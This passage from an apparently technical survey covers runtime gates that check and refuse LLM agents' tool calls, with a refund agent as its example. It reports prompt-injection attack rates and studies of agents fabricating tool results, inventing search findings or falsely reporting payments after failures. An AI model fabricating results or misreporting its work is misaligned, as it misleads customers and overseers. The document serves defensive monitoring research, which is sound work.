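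Telecom is the fairest test because its benign tasks rarely require changing data. There, benign success barely changed (75.1% without the gate, 75.3% with it), while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Outside telecom, attack success rates were low partly because the agent could do very little. The gate has not been tested on DTap with an agent authorized to make payments. The gate permitted no calls that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that succeeded despite it. The harm was in the agent's text, such as a false statement about a bill.

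### Contracts that separate the agent's faults from others'

A payment can break a rule because the agent misbehaved or because another system gave it bad information. Assume-guarantee contracts, which engineers use to design software-controlled machinery, separate these cases. The assumption is what the environment must provide, and the guarantee is what the component must then do. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies these contracts to tool calls with a system called ContrAgent. For a refund agent, the assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee might be that refunds stay within the authorised limit.

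After each event, a contract is "idle" if the assumption has failed and no later event can repair it, "fail" if the guarantee has failed beyond repair while the assumption may still hold, and "active" otherwise. The gate blocks the event in both the idle and fail cases, but the report attributes the idle case to the environment and the fail case to the agent.

In one of the paper's examples, the guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits a refund to $42. In temporal logic, this amounts to

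(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

where U means "until" and G means "always". If the agent proposes a $50 refund after approval, the formula becomes permanently false and the gate blocks the call. The automaton compiled from such a formula never stores an amount. For each call, ContrAgent works out whether "refund", "approval" and "amount ≤ 42" are true and gives the automaton only those answers, so the automaton stays finite however many amounts are possible. Counts and totals stay outside the automaton too.

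The formula has the same gap as the refund table, because an approval for order 17 followed by a $30 refund on order 42 satisfies it. ContrAgent also has a condition that compares a field of the call with a stored value, which could hold the approved order's number. With a single stored value, though, approving a second order would overwrite the first order's number.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, where agents follow written procedures in seven customer-service settings. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks it was kept from carrying out.

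| Gemini 2.5 Flash with | Success | Safety | Added time (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The contracts come from the same procedures that decide which tasks are forbidden, so high safety is expected. It is more informative that the model refused so much permitted work when it had to apply the procedure itself. With the procedure in the prompt, its success rate was 18% on tasks with ten or more constraints. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt-based approach's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%.

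The evidence on prompt injection is weaker. In recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, ContrAgent would have reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. Its contracts block calls whose target, such as an email address, came from a tool's output and is not legitimate for the task. The legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment wouldn't have. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work.

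### Consent as an event

The data in an approval or a customer's "yes" matter as much as the data in the payment. Suppose the shop also requires the customer's consent. The agent offers £40 on order 17, and the customer types "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi's keyword test accepts this message, but the resulting event records only that a message contained "yes". Because the event omits what the customer agreed to, it unlocks every change.

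LEANGUARD instead treats consent as a response to one exact proposal. The gate's software builds a record of the action, its arguments, the order concerned, the details shown to the customer and the relevant state of the database. A confirmation counts only if it matches this record and nobody has revoked or used it. If the shop takes confirmations only from a button beside the proposal, the two designs behave as follows:

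| After the agent proposes £40 on order 17 | Keyword test | Single-use confirmation of the exact proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer types "yes, but not that one", and the agent pays | Allows the payment | Refuses, because nobody pressed the button |
| The customer agrees, and the agent pays £400 | Allows the payment | Refuses, because the amount differs |
| The customer agrees, and the agent pays £40 twice | Allows both payments | Refuses the second |
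| The customer agrees, but the order changes before payment | Allows the payment | Refuses, and the customer has to confirm again |

If the customer confirms a £40 payment on order 42, that confirmation permits only that payment. If the customer replies "yes, but not that one", the agent has to find out which order they meant and make a new proposal. A manager's approval needs a separate record tied to the manager's login, so that the customer's click can't count as the manager's approval.

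A single-use confirmation must also remain single-use when a reply is lost. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The gate issues a single-use token, a code that authorises one call, and the transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost, so the agent asks again. If the gate tracks only used tokens, it issues a new one for the same confirmation, and the user pays twice. When the researchers deliberately gave agents uncertain results, the agents repeated an equivalent call in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58.0% of those with a lost acknowledgement.

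They propose recording use against the confirmation instead of the token. The gate keeps a permanent record for each pair of action and confirmation, including how many times the action may happen, usually once. Before sending the call, the gate marks the record as in progress and attaches a fixed key to the call so the bank can recognise a retry. If the bank doesn't honour the key, the record still limits how often the gate admits the payment as new, but a retry could move the money twice.

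The gate also has to recognise when two calls describe the same action in different text, such as "£40" and "40.00 GBP". Xu and colleagues tested 324 pairs of equivalent calls. With rules written for each tool, the share of pairs not recognised as equivalent fell from 13.9% to 0.9%.

If customers can only type or speak, a program has to interpret their words, and the bound record is only as accurate as that interpretation. In the τ²-bench tests of LEANGUARD, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and an audit found errors such as an approval that omitted the customer's payment limit. A model could likewise misread "yes, but not that one" as consent to the refund on order 17. The gate would then wrongly make that one payment, but would still block a different amount, another order or a second payment.

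## What a model does after a refusal

When the gate refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as part of the conversation and chooses its next step. Suppose the refund agent tries to refund order 17 before a manager has approved it. After the refusal, the agent might wait for the manager, send the same call again, or tell the customer that the money is on its way. The gate blocks the unapproved payment in all three cases, but the customer's experience depends on how the model reacts.

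### Every call needs an answer

Even a gate that silently drops a call has to return some result to the model. The theory of run-time monitoring formalizes this situation as the mandatory results automaton. The automaton stands between a program and the system the program acts on, and it must return a result for each attempted action before the program can attempt another. It can run the action to get the result or make one up. Some older formal models let a monitor suppress an action without specifying what the program would receive instead.

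An invented "OK" for a dropped payment would be a silent error as *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, defines the term, because it is wrong but has the right format and raises no exception. Ordinary software produces such errors too. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes "soft failures", in which a web service returns the success code "200 OK" for a call that has failed. One of the toolkit's components prompts a language model to look for these failures after each call.

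*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from the agent through the connecting software to the tool, rather than of the tool alone. A gate that drops calls adds another point in that chain where an error can go unreported.

### What agents do when a failure is silent

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how much an explicit error helps agents notice a failure. In 1,920 trials with six models, the researchers made tools fail in different ways. Agents recognised that something had gone wrong in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

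A prompt that asked for a check after every call did not eliminate the gap. Reasoning versions of models noticed less and changed their plans more often than the ordinary versions, but they did not recover more often.

Noticing a failure did not guarantee recovery either. Even without faults, two runs reached the same result only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. The experiment therefore supports using explicit errors to make agents aware of a failure more than it supports using them to get the task done.

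An agent that misses a failure may also invent the missing result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests this in 16 domains with eight types of failure. The agent has to call a tool, receives an unusable reply and has no other way to find the requested value. The agent's honesty depended most on whether the reply signalled the failure, and less on the prompt supplied by the agent framework. None of the nine frameworks audited specified what a model should do after a tool failure. Adding a defence to the prompt reduced dishonest answers by an order of magnitude, so developers can reduce fabrication even when they can't change the tool.

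A dropped payment would probably resemble the unsignalled failures in these experiments, although none of them tested a gate.

### When an empty reply is honest

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (*Search Engines Never Say No*, 2026) tested several ways of telling an agent that a search had failed. For each of 557 questions, they removed every passage containing the answer from a Wikipedia index. In one condition, the ordinary search tool still returned its five best matches, all irrelevant. In the others, the tool returned one of five kinds of notice.

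For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the average share of questions on which the agent admitted that it didn't know changed as follows:

| What the search tool returned | Agent admitted not knowing |
| --- | --- |
| Irrelevant passages | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare code meaning "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code with an explanation | 83.7% |
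| The code, an explanation and advice on what to do next | 92.5% |

The empty list worked as well as the bare code because an empty list from a search tool means that the search found nothing. But an empty reply from a payment tool may mean that the payment went through, so a gate can't use the same neutral reply for every tool it guards.

The stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, responded differently. With the explained notice, they admitted not knowing in only 3.2% of cases, up from 1.4%. They answered from memory instead and were right 39% of the time. An instruction in the system prompt raised the rate of admissions to 17.3%. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, almost never admitted not knowing. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning included a finding that the tool had never returned.

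A model can reasonably answer a question about Wikipedia from memory, but it can't know from memory whether a bank has paid a refund. The result is still a reason not to rely on the refusal message alone. The developer can also use the system prompt to give the agent a standing instruction not to report a payment unless the payment call succeeds.

### Bare denials and explained refusals

Sankar and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal in their τ²-bench tests of LEANGUARD. The agent received either a bare denial, which showed only that the call had not run, or an explained refusal, which also included the failed rules and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

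Explained refusals reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents also recovered more often, meaning they met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. Recovered actions rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions (p = 0.02). Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

| Qwen model | Blocked calls per denied action: bare, explained | Recovered actions: bare, explained | Task success: bare, explained |
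| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8B | 1.39, 1.39 | 5, 5 | 41.4%, 45.3% |
| 2B | 1.92, 1.38 | 8, 13 | 66.9%, 72.7% |
| 4B | 1.63, 1.48 | 9, 12 | 79.5%, 82.4% |
| 9B | 1.54, 1.24 | 9, 8 | 80.9%, 83.1% |
| 27B | 1.81, 1.26 | 3, 10 | 75.9%, 71.2% |

Explanations reduced repeated attempts in every model except the smallest. With explanations, the largest model recovered more actions but completed fewer tasks. The explanations can't account for most of that loss, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved with bare denials but not with explanations, the gate refused nothing in the run with explanations. Each task ran only once per condition and the models' output was partly random, so the two runs could diverge before the gate refused any action.

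The 9.1% recovery rate is not as poor as it looks, because many of the denied actions should never have been attempted. If the policy forbids cancelling a ticket, the best response is to tell the customer so. Other actions needed an earlier step or someone's approval. Only 252 of the 1,613 policy denials were due to argument values, where a different value might have made the call legal.

For those 252, Sankar and colleagues built a search that looks for a small change to the call and proves that the policy permits the result. It found one in 88 cases, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of them, the change sent a refund to the order's original payment method. The search ran only after the experiment, so the agents never saw its suggestions. A gate could include such a suggestion in its refusal and let the model decide whether to use it, which avoids the main danger of silently replacing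 one call with another.

### The failed call as a bad example

The failed call usually stays in the conversation, followed by an error message, and having the call there may make the model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this effect in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using simulated tool calls and repairs to short Python programs.

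Let C be the conversation before the failed call a, let o be the error message, and let π(a | C) be the probability that the model writes a. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

G is positive if the error makes the model less likely to write the same call again, but it was negative for all six models. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models always chose their most probable next token, they wrote the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

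To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement n, which reveals nothing about whether the call worked. The increase in repetition then splits into two parts:

−G = [log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)] + [log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, n)]

The first bracket is the effect of having the call's text in the conversation, which accounted for 83% of the increase. The second is the effect of learning that the call failed, which was small. It slightly raised repetition for tool calls, perhaps because the error message included the tool's name and argument again, but slightly lowered it for program repairs, so the models made some use of the error.

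The remedies that worked kept the model from copying the failed call. Replacing the call with a description generated by the software removed 76% of the effect and eliminated exact repeats. A developer who controls the decoder can also ban calls that have already failed. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again was worst for repetition. It made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent because it returned the model to the conversation that had produced the mistake. Agent-C avoids this problem by penalising the rejected choice after it backtracks.

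If a refund agent tries to pay £40 before the manager approves the payment, the call is refused. Once the manager approves it, the correct next call is identical to the refused one. The decoder must therefore lift its ban on the refused call when the state changes, or the refund can never go through.

Gumaan's study tested six models, all tiny by current standards, and the copying effect weakened as model size increased. The comparison by Sankar and colleagues is compatible with these results. Their 0.8-billion-parameter model repeated blocked calls just as often with explanations as without, while the larger models repeated them less often with explanations. In both conditions, the model was told that the call had not run, so the comparison shows the value of an explanation but not whether the refused call itself did harm.

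### Where the refusal appears

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, kept the content of error messages the same but varied where they appeared in the conversation. Their two controlled studies covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They distinguished three kinds of error: temporary errors, after which the model should repeat the call; errors it could fix with a different value; and errors after which it should stop and tell the user.

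Models often took the wrong next action when the error was just left in the tool's result. After a temporary error, for example, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Adding one sentence of advice there improved the next action in five of the six, though the position of the advice still mattered.

One arrangement removed the failed call and its result, and put the same advice in a note added to the user's earlier message. Most models handled this well, but Llama-3.1-8B kept making calls after errors it could do nothing about. Even with "Do not call any tool again" added, it did not stop in any of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the failed call was kept and the note came in a new message after it.

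The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the original conversation, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the failed call kept and a new message added. When the two Llama models were excluded, the two arrangements performed almost identically on the artificial tasks. Woo and colleagues therefore don't recommend a single arrangement for every model.

Keeping the failed call in the conversation and adding a new message raised the share of correct next actions by 34.4 percentage points compared with leaving the conversation unchanged. The test covered 30 failure points from only six real coding sessions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

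Woo and colleagues then built this arrangement into the software that runs the model. The software has to guess the type of error from the error's text. It raised success on explicit errors in the ToolMaze benchmark by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for large ones, even though it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*.

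A program given the exact type of each error did even better on ToolMaze, by 16.8 and 18.5 points. A gate has the same advantage when it refuses a call, because the failed rule is already identified.

The test most like a gate's refusal was a coding task in which a data service denied access. With the new message, two Qwen3 models reported the problem in all 12 runs and made only one request each time. Without it, one model reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a file of invented results in 33%, while the other did each in 50%. Each model had only six tasks.

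These tests didn't measure the risk of a double payment when an agent retries after a lost reply. When a gate refuses a call, by contrast, the call never reaches the bank, and the refusal message to the model should include that fact.

### When the refusal is the problem

A refusal may also come from a badly designed check. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) studied 8,199 runs of LibreDB Studio, a database program they contribute to, using 39 open models and one commercial model. The program's agent inspects a database, runs queries and files a report in which every claim must cite something the run found.

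The server refused 14,008 tool calls, and 69.3% of these were attempts to file the final report. Of the 2,100 failed runs that the researchers could classify by model, 75.7% had used at least one tool, so many agents had done some of the work before they failed.

The server's rules contradicted each other in one case. The tool for presenting an answer required a field called "presentation", but the reporting tool refused calls that contained it. When a model put a correct value for this field in a call to the reporting tool, the refusal message only instructed it to remove the field, and the server later failed the run because the value was missing. A better refusal would have named the tool where the field belonged.

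In four other refused calls, a model supplied three correct values under the wrong field names or in the wrong form. The server listed the three required fields as missing, but the model sent the same arrangement all four times. The message contained the information needed to correct the call, which suggests that clearer wording isn't always enough.

Bozoğlan and colleagues made five changes to the server without changing any models or prompts. Several of the changes let the server accept a call with a recognisable formatting mistake, such as a call missing one field and containing one unknown field that could only be a misspelling of it.

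| Model | Passed before | Passed after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| granite4.2:3b | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| mistral-nemo:12b | 18 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| llama3.1:8b | 10 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| cogito:8b | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| glm4 | 0 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| deepseek-r1:8b | 18 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

The changes may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers retested settings that had scored badly, so some scores would probably have risen anyway. The earlier scores of three models also combined runs from different days and settings. In many runs in the wider study, a memory problem made models look as if they had failed to act.

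The same tolerance would be riskier for payments. A gate can accept different ways of writing the same value, such as "40.00 GBP" for £40, but it should refuse a call whose meaning is uncertain. If it guesses which order the agent meant, it may pay the wrong customer.

### Halt, block or warn

The gate also has to decide what happens after a second or third illegal call. AgentLTL, the rule language described by Elkoussy and Perez, lets a developer choose one of four responses for each rule:

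- **Hard stop:** the gate blocks the call and ends the run.
- **Soft block:** the gate blocks the call and returns a structured error. After a set number of violations, it ends the run.
- **Block and warn:** the gate blocks the call and returns a warning. If the model's very next call is identical, the gate lets it through.
- **Tolerate:** the gate logs a warning and lets the call run.

Elkoussy and Perez tested two of these responses on artificial procedures that needed 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. They ran each model 360 times per setting. The soft block ended a run after three violations of the same rule. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the finished run satisfied.

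| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. The soft block did worse than block and warn for six models, and worse than no enforcement for three. A stricter response can lower the score because the rules also require certain calls, and a run that ends early never makes them. The models rarely used the option to insist on a blocked call, so it doesn't explain the difference.

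Block and warn would still be a poor choice for refunds. An agent that sends R twice in s3 would pay without approval, because the gate treats the identical retry as a decision to override the warning. Gumaan's results also suggest that a small model may repeat a call just because its text is in the conversation. Block and warn is better suited to advice, like the warnings from McNeile and Simons's advisory machines.

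The gate can keep refusing an early payment without ending the run. A separate limit on the number of calls would stop an agent that keeps retrying. When the agent reaches that limit, handing the conversation to a person preserves the work already done, whereas a hard stop could leave the customer without an answer.

### An explained refusal for the refund agent

*Refusals and recovery*, a documentation page for software that guides agents through a state machine, describes a structured format for refusals. If the model requests an action too early, the refusal contains an error type, the requested action and the actions that are currently valid. The software uses a different error type for an action that doesn't exist, so the model can distinguish a real action requested too early from one it invented.

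If the refund agent tries to pay in s3, the gate could return:

```
{
  "status": "refused",
  "executed": false,
  "requested": "pay 40 GBP on order 17",
  "rule": "A manager must approve a refund before payment.",
  "state": "proposed (unchanged)",
  "calls_allowed_now": [],
  "waiting_for": "the manager's decision",
  "message_for_customer": "Your refund is awaiting approval."
}
```

The first two fields make it hard to mistake the refusal for a successful payment. Following Gumaan's remedy, the request appears as a short description rather than a copy of the call. The unchanged state lets the model continue from the existing proposal instead of restarting the refund.

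The list of allowed calls is empty because s3 permits only A, the manager's decision, which the model can't make. In the loop that *Refusals and recovery* describes, the agent picks the next step from the list of valid actions, so an empty list would leave it with nothing to do. The refusal therefore also names the event the agent is waiting for. If the agent had tried to pay in s2, the list would contain the tools for looking up the order and proposing a refund.

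The gate can compute the list by checking which calls the composed machines would accept in their current states. When a rule depends on data, the list should give the call's arguments as well as the tool's name. After approval of a £40 payment on order 17, for example, it should contain that specific payment rather than payments in general.

Timeouts need a separate format from refusals. The software in *Refusals and recovery* returns a timeout as a kind of refusal, even though the action may continue in the background, and the example in the paper lists the same action as a valid next step. Repeating the action is fine when fetching a report. For a payment, the reply should mark the outcome as unknown, and the agent should check with the bank before trying again.

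### What a refusal should not disclose

The model might tell the customer anything the refusal contains. If the fraud team has placed a hold, a refusal that names the hold could warn the person under investigation. The gate can instead return a general reason, such as "this refund needs a manual review".

A vague refusal is also risky, because the model may give the customer a false reason, such as a fault at the bank. The gate can reduce this risk by supplying a true sentence for the model to pass on, as in the example above. It should use the same sentence for other cases that need review, or customers could learn to recognise a fraud hold by its wording.

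Refusals can also leak data about other people. If the agent requests order 42 and receives "this order belongs to another customer", the reply reveals that the order exists. The gate should return the same reply whether the order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist.

Exact limits are a harder case. An honest agent can use the information that payments above £500 need a second approval, but so could a dishonest customer, who might request an £800 refund as two payments of £400. Hiding the limit gives little protection, since anyone can find it by trying different amounts. A limit on the customer's daily total is more reliable, because splitting the refund doesn't get around it.

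Error text from the tools needs filtering because it can contain file names, database details or instructions planted by an attacker. The software in *Refusals and recovery* passes exception text straight to the agent so that the agent can respond to the actual fault. A gate can instead choose from a fixed set of explanations and fill in only values it has checked.

Explaining refusals might also help an attacker look for calls that the policy permits. The LEANGUARD attack tests don't settle this, because Sankar and colleagues ran them both with explained refusals and with no gate, but not with unexplained refusals.

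Developers need more detail about a refusal than the model does. LibreDB Studio's log recorded why the server refused each call but left out the arguments the model had sent, so for ten days Bozoğlan and colleagues could see that fields were missing but not that the model had put the right values elsewhere. A gate can keep the full call and the exact rule in a restricted log and send the model only what it needs to continue.

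## Obligations, dead ends and what a gate can guarantee

The refund machine can prevent a payment before approval, but it can't make the agent pay afterwards. Suppose the agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, proposes a £40 refund and gets the manager's approval. It then thanks the customer and ends the conversation. Every event is legal, so the gate blocks nothing, even though the customer hasn't received the refund.

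### Safety properties and obligations

"Never pay before approval" is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. "Pay every approved refund" is an obligation, which requires that some event occur before the run ends. The two differ in when a violation becomes final.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the exact definition of a safety property. Let Γ be the set of runs that meet the requirement, σ any run, σ[..i] its first i events and τ any continuation. Γ is a safety property if

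σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

In words, every violating run reaches, after finitely many events, a point that no continuation can repair. A run that begins VLPR reaches that point at its fourth event. A run that stops after VLPA violates the obligation to pay, but the violation becomes final only when the run ends, because following VLPA with R would have met the obligation.

Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps and can only halt it enforces safety properties and nothing else. The argument has three steps:

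1. The monitor judges each run by itself, without knowing what the program would do in other runs.
2. The monitor doesn't know the future. If the trace so far violates the policy, the monitor has to halt the program now, because the program might stop before a later event repairs the violation.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Together, these conditions give the definition above. A halting monitor for "pay every approved refund" would have to end the run as soon as the manager approved a refund, because the refund would still be unpaid. Ending the run would then prevent the payment the monitor was supposed to ensure. A gate that refuses a call and lets the run continue has the same limitation, because Schneider treats replacing a forbidden step with a permitted one as essentially the same as halting.

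The first step also excludes some rules about secrecy. Whether a message to the customer reveals a fraud hold depends on what the agent writes to customers without a hold, so no gate can determine this from one trace.

Schneider specifies these monitors as security automata, state machines that reject any event that has no transition from the current state. One of his examples uses two states to forbid sending messages after reading a file. The refund table is a security automaton with final states added.

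### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

Later research gave monitors more power. An edit automaton can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions on the program's behalf, so it can enforce some requirements that aren't safety properties.

Suppose the shop must send a written notice with every refund. An edit automaton could hold back the payment until the agent has written the notice, then release both. If the agent never writes one, no payment goes out. The automaton could also insert the missing payment in the opening example, because the approval determines the order and the amount.

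Each power has limits when the program is a language model. The model needs a result for the payment call before it can make another call, and the gate can't supply a bank reference for a payment it is still holding. The gate can insert a call only if it can work out every argument, and it can't insert the manager's approval at all. If the gate inserts the payment, the model no longer chooses that step, just as in a workflow.

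### Refusing to let the agent finish

A gate can enforce part of an obligation without inserting anything if it treats the end of the run as an event, D (for "done"). The rule "no D while an approved refund is unpaid" is a safety property, and the gate enforces it by refusing D. In many agent loops, the run ends when the model replies without a tool call, so the program has to treat such a reply as an attempt to finish.

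This guarantees that the agent has paid the refund if it finishes, but not that it will finish. The agent could keep making permitted but useless calls until it runs out of time or money, and the program would then have to stop it before it paid the refund.

A deadline doesn't solve this problem. The gate can't enforce one by refusing events, because it can't stop time from passing. "Pay within 24 hours of approval" is nonetheless a safety property, because a violation shows in a finite trace. Schneider similarly notes that a maximum waiting time for a shared resource is a safety property, but a ban on waiting forever is not.

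### Events the gate cannot refuse

Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's account to address this limitation by distinguishing actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. Engineers had already made a similar distinction in supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham developed in the 1980s for systems such as production lines. In that theory, an event is controllable if the supervisor can prevent it and uncontrollable otherwise. For a gate, the agent's tool calls are controllable, but the manager's decision, the customer's answer and a tool's result are not.

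Let L be the set of event sequences that could happen if the gate refused nothing, and K the set of all beginnings of acceptable complete runs. The gate can permit exactly the sequences in K only if, for every sequence s in K and every uncontrollable event u,

su ∈ L ⇒ su ∈ K

No uncontrollable event may turn an acceptable beginning into one with no acceptable continuation. If one can, the gate has to refuse an earlier action.

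Suppose the refund agent also has a tool, C, that cancels an order. The shop requires a refund for every cancelled order before the run ends. A payment still needs approval, and the manager can approve (A) or reject (N). A rejection is final, and nobody can undo a cancellation.

The agent plans to cancel the order before proposing the refund. Cancelling breaks no ordering rule, and it also passes the prefix test that Tiffany and colleagues use, because the sequence CPAR is acceptable. But the manager may reject the proposal, which gives CPN. The order is then cancelled, and the shop owes a refund that the rules forbid it to pay.

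The gate can't refuse N. Refusing P wouldn't help either, because the cancelled order would still have no refund. The last event it could usefully refuse was C.

| When the agent tries to cancel | What could go wrong | Gate's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No refund proposed | The manager may reject the proposal | Refuse |
| Refund proposed | The manager may reject it | Refuse |
| Refund rejected | The refund can never follow | Refuse |
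| Refund approved | Nothing, if payments always succeed | Allow |

The prefix test passes if some continuation ends well, but the stricter test passes only if the agent can still reach a good ending whatever the manager decides.

If the bank can also reject a payment permanently, the agent has to wait until the payment has succeeded before it cancels. Suppose the shop also requires a cancellation for every refunded order, and the warehouse can reject cancellations because the parcel has left. Then paying first and cancelling first can both lead to a dead end, so the shop has to add another way out, such as reversing the payment or handing the case to a person.

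An early refusal makes a customer wait for the cancellation even if the manager would have approved the refund, and the parcel may ship in the meantime. If managers always approve refunds below £50, the shop can remove N from the model for those orders and let the agent cancel at once. The guarantee then depends on managers continuing to approve those refunds.

### A game between the agent and its environment

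Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, apply this kind of reasoning to tool calls, with rules that a language model has translated from a written manual. In their main example, an agent books business trips and has to check the distance before any booking:

¬(train booked ∨ flight booked) W distance checked

W ("weak until") requires the left side to hold until the right side happens, or throughout the run if the right side never happens. The ordinary "until", U, also requires the right side to happen eventually. For the refund agent, ¬R W A only forbids paying before approval, whereas ¬R U A also fails if the manager never approves.

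MENTOR states obligations separately, with F for "eventually":

F(train booked successfully ∨ flight booked successfully)

A failed booking doesn't meet this obligation. If the manual lets the agent give up in some situation, the formula has to include that situation. The refund agent's obligation could be F(paid ∨ rejected), so that the agent can also finish after a rejection.

MENTOR compiles the formulas into a two-player game before the agent starts work. The agent moves by making a call, and the environment moves by choosing the result. Each position in the game records what the rest of the run must satisfy. In each position, MENTOR marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it advances an open obligation. The agent may make any call that isn't unsafe, even if it makes no progress.

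At the start of a trip from Toronto to Chicago, both bookings and "done" are unsafe, and the distance check is "progressing". Once the agent knows the distance is 700 km, it can book a flight. "Done" remains unsafe until the airline confirms the booking. In the cancellation example, C would be unsafe in a game of this kind until the manager approves, because the environment can answer P with N.

MENTOR can deliver its verdicts as text. When it blocks a call, it returns the broken rule and a specific call to make instead. For instance, if the agent tries to book a train first, MENTOR returns the call that checks the distance from Toronto to Chicago. When a call is legal but an obligation is open, MENTOR runs the call and adds a reminder to the result.

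With access to the model's token probabilities, MENTOR can also intervene while the model writes. It sets the probability of a token to zero if the token can lead only to unsafe tool names. It raises the probability p of a token that continues a progressing call to

p + ηb

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The experiments used η = 0.5, and b starts at 1 and grows each time the agent fails to make the call. If a progressing call starts with a probability of 1% and the alternatives are legal, the first boost raises it to 0.51/1.5, or 34%. With b = 2, it rises to about 50%. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because two arguments can each be acceptable but break a rule together.

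### How well MENTOR worked

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on eight domains from three benchmarks of procedure-following: MANTRA, AgentOrca and SOP-Bench. They ran each task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. These are some of the results:

| Tasks | Model | No gate | Text | Text and token changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentOrca, bank | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 76% | 43% |
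| AgentOrca, bank | Qwen3.6 27B | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| AgentOrca, healthcare | Qwen3 8B | 23% | 92% | 79% |
| MANTRA, airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 61% | not tested |
| MANTRA, airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 64% | not tested |
| MANTRA, retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% | not tested |

Text alone usually worked better. The main exception was Llama 3.1 on MANTRA, where the model often did not follow the advice. In one domain it passed 9% of tasks with text alone and 42% with the token changes.

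Haiku improved mostly in consistency. Its average success in a single airline run was 67% with or without MENTOR, but with MENTOR it more often succeeded on all five attempts at a task. The size of some other gains is uncertain because the paper reports different scores for the same model without a gate. For Qwen3 8B on the same 47 tasks, one table has 45% and another 28%.

The SOP-Bench scores appear only in an appendix, because Anand and colleagues found that the benchmark's scorer doesn't check call arguments. In 68% of the patient-intake runs that Qwen3 8B "passed" without a gate, the agent registered a patient with details that didn't match its own lookups.

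Blocking an action without guidance could leave an obligation unmet. In one MANTRA task, the user asked for a business-class flight that the manual didn't allow, so the agent should have booked economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and in five runs the agent booked no flight.

MENTOR's guarantee for obligations has an exception. In the MANTRA tests, it accepted "done" after 25 calls even if an obligation was still open. A shop could hand the case to a person at that point instead.

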